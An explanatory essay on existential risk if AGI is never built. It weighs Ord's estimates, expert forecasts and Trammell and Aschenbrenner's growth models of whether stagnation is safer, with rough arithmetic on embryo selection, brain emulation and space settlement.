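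Even without the AI row, the remaining risks include some danger from AI, because AI far short of AGI could help someone build a pathogen. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord expects language models to let more people do this unless developers remove the ability. He also thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, because the worst emissions path now looks unrealistic and scientists have narrowed the range of likely warming. Nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and he expected arsenals to grow once the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired in early 2026. The news on pandemics is mixed. Scientists developed Covid vaccines within a year, compared with the previous record of about four years for mumps in the 1960s, but risky research on viruses continues much as before.

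Nuclear war looks surprisingly unlikely to end civilisation in Ord's list of risks, partly because he knew of no established way for today's arsenals to cause extinction. But 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports his view that great-power wars add more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century. Such wars could also lead governments to build engineered diseases or rush dangerous technologies. Some of that added risk would remain without AGI.

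In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance of a less extreme catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent.

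The experts' answers imply a risk of about 5 percent from causes other than AI, whether progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15 percent and the risk from AI is 10 percent, which leaves 5 percent. With slow progress, the risk from AI is 2 percent, and the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the total risk to AI. The total would therefore be roughly 2/0.3, or 7 percent, which leaves about 5 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

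Ord is much more pessimistic than the panel. His estimate of the risk without AI is higher than theirs, even though most disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild, and so would not count towards his estimate. Some of the difference arises because he includes dystopias, which need not kill anyone, and covers a slightly longer period. The rest may reflect how much such estimates depend on who makes them.

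### Whether standing still is safe

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a world where technology stops advancing would be less safe, even if new technology creates most of these dangers. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is, and has to keep going to reach safety at the top. A world that had stopped inventing in the 1920s, for example, would have kept burning fossil fuels without developing good alternatives.

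Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this into a model. Each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, and the chance of surviving depends on the sum of those risks over time:

chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

total risk = sum over all technology levels of (yearly risk × years spent there)

Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year and takes 200 years to cross, after which the risk disappears. The chance of surviving it is 82 percent. Crossing twice as fast raises that chance to 90 percent. If progress stops partway, the risk never goes away, and the chance of survival falls to 37 percent over 1,000 years and below 1 percent over 5,000.

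Faster progress helps here only because safety lies ahead. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a reason to expect safety, which is that richer societies can afford more of it. In their second model:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Society could lower x by banning a risky product or paying for disease monitoring. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. If people consume as much as they can, the yearly risk doubles too. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls by half and the risk becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was. They could instead consume 41 percent more than before at the same risk.

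As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the best policy reduces the risk fast enough that civilisation has a real chance of lasting indefinitely. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

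The result is different if the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from living with it. If each new technology carries a one-time risk when it is developed, moving faster only changes when people take that risk, while stopping avoids the risks of technologies not yet developed. Building a superintelligent machine might be a risk of this kind, but nobody takes it in a world without AGI. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases remain dangerous every year that people can use them, so the case against stagnation is stronger without AGI.

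How much stagnation matters also depends on how far ahead one looks. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and a very dangerous period lies ahead. If the risk is now 0.01 percent a year and the dangerous period would carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, about 6,900 years of stagnation would carry the same total risk. Someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years should then prefer stagnation.

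A society can also become safer without inventing anything. Ord describes sequencing methods that could spot an unknown virus in waste water, and ventilation and ultraviolet light that could stop germs from spreading indoors. These exist already, and people could keep installing them long after research had slowed. The models don't include this kind of progress. It also weakens MacAskill's comparison to a climber who stays where she is, because such a society could still use the time to reduce its risks.

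Low growth might leave little choice anyway. In the first version of the model, from 2019, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy greatly increases the danger and returns to research diminish rapidly. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find, which makes that warning more worrying.

### Whether the danger would pass

MacAskill's argument works only if continued progress eventually brings humanity to safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that this period will end soon.

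He shows why it matters with a simple model in which every century carries the same risk r:

expected number of further centuries = (1 − r)/r

If existential risk stays at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect five more centuries. Without AI, the remaining risk is 8.7 percent per century, and humanity can expect about ten and a half. Removing the largest risk therefore only doubles the expected future, unless the other risks fall as well. If the total risk fell to 0.1 percent per century, humanity could expect 999 more centuries.

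Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. If all countries acted as one, for instance, a government that now protects 5 percent of the world's people would protect everyone, so it would have up to 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. That is a large improvement but far short of what he thinks is necessary.

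He considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three arguments but objects to Aschenbrenner's early model, in which consumption causes the risk. Engineered diseases come from better technology, so people can't remove that danger by buying fewer goods. Research on safety can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. The model also assumes that governments choose the best policy, but each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety, and politicians face elections every few years.

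In the 2024 model, technology raises risk directly and the risk curve can still turn down, which answers the objection about consumption. The objection about governments is harder to answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth usually increases total risk only if policy fails badly enough or growth itself adds to the danger, but weak spending on biodefence after Covid suggests that policy often does fail.

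Settling space is the third reason to expect the time of perils to end. Thorstad accepts that it would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that AI could end the time of perils by helping people manage every other risk. That could not happen without transformative AI. A world without it would be safer at first but might stay moderately dangerous for longer.

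### Other routes to radical change

People could still transform human life without AGI, but the possible routes depend on why AGI was never built. If no computer can match a human mind, a computer can't emulate one either, but genetic selection and space settlement would still be possible. If developers ran out of good ideas for building AI, emulation would also still be possible. A government strict enough to ban AGI would probably ban emulations too.

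The dates below are rough guesses based on the calculations that follow.

| Route | When it might have large effects | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection for intelligence | From the 2060s for research; about three centuries to reach Bostrom's posthuman level | Weak genetic predictions and public opposition |
| Brain emulation | 2100 or later | Data on how a particular brain works |
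| Space settlement | Several centuries from now | Surviving without supplies from Earth |

Parents who use IVF can already pay companies to predict their embryos' intelligence from DNA. A simple formula gives the expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score:

gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × i × √(R²/2)

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo should exceed the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the genetic score predicts in the population. The division by two reflects the smaller genetic differences between siblings. If the score predicts 5 percent of the variance, the gain is about 3.7 IQ points. At 50 percent, it would be about 11.5.

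Even the smaller gain could matter for research if nearly all parents used embryo selection, because it would roughly double the number of children who score above 145. But most parents conceive without IVF, many people oppose the practice of selecting embryos this way, and a child from an embryo chosen in 2030 won't start a research career until the late 2050s.

Reaching Bostrom's threshold would take far longer. The most intelligent person alive is perhaps six standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is about eight above it, or 120 points. At 11.5 points per generation, that would take ten or eleven generations, or about 300 years, assuming the gains keep adding up far beyond the observed range. Scientists might shorten this by making eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells and selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory. They have bred mice from eggs made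 from stem cells, but the technique isn't ready for people.

Emulation would have the most sudden effects. Bostrom points out that once one emulation worked, its owner could copy it with all its skills within minutes or hours, given enough computers. The supply of skilled labour could then grow as explosively as in models of full automation. Emulation would in effect be transformative machine intelligence, achieved by copying a mind instead of designing one.

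Over about 40 years, the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell 165-fold, to $100. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a further 8,600-fold fall, which would take roughly 70 years at the same rate. Even then, researchers would need to learn how the mapped neurons behave.

Space settlement is the slowest route, at least if it has to produce Bostrom's trillion people. A population of 8 billion growing by 1 percent a year would take about 485 years to reach a trillion, and demographers expect the world's population to shrink instead. Nobody has yet built a sealed habitat that keeps people alive indefinitely. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years inside Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona, and its managers had to pump in oxygen. Reaching the nearest star beyond the Sun would take about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe.

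Even a small settlement on Mars might still protect humanity if it could survive without Earth. Thorstad is right that distance offers little protection against a hostile superintelligence, but without AGI, engineered diseases are the largest specific danger on Ord's list. The journey to Mars takes more than six months with current rockets, long enough for most outbreaks on board to become obvious before landing.
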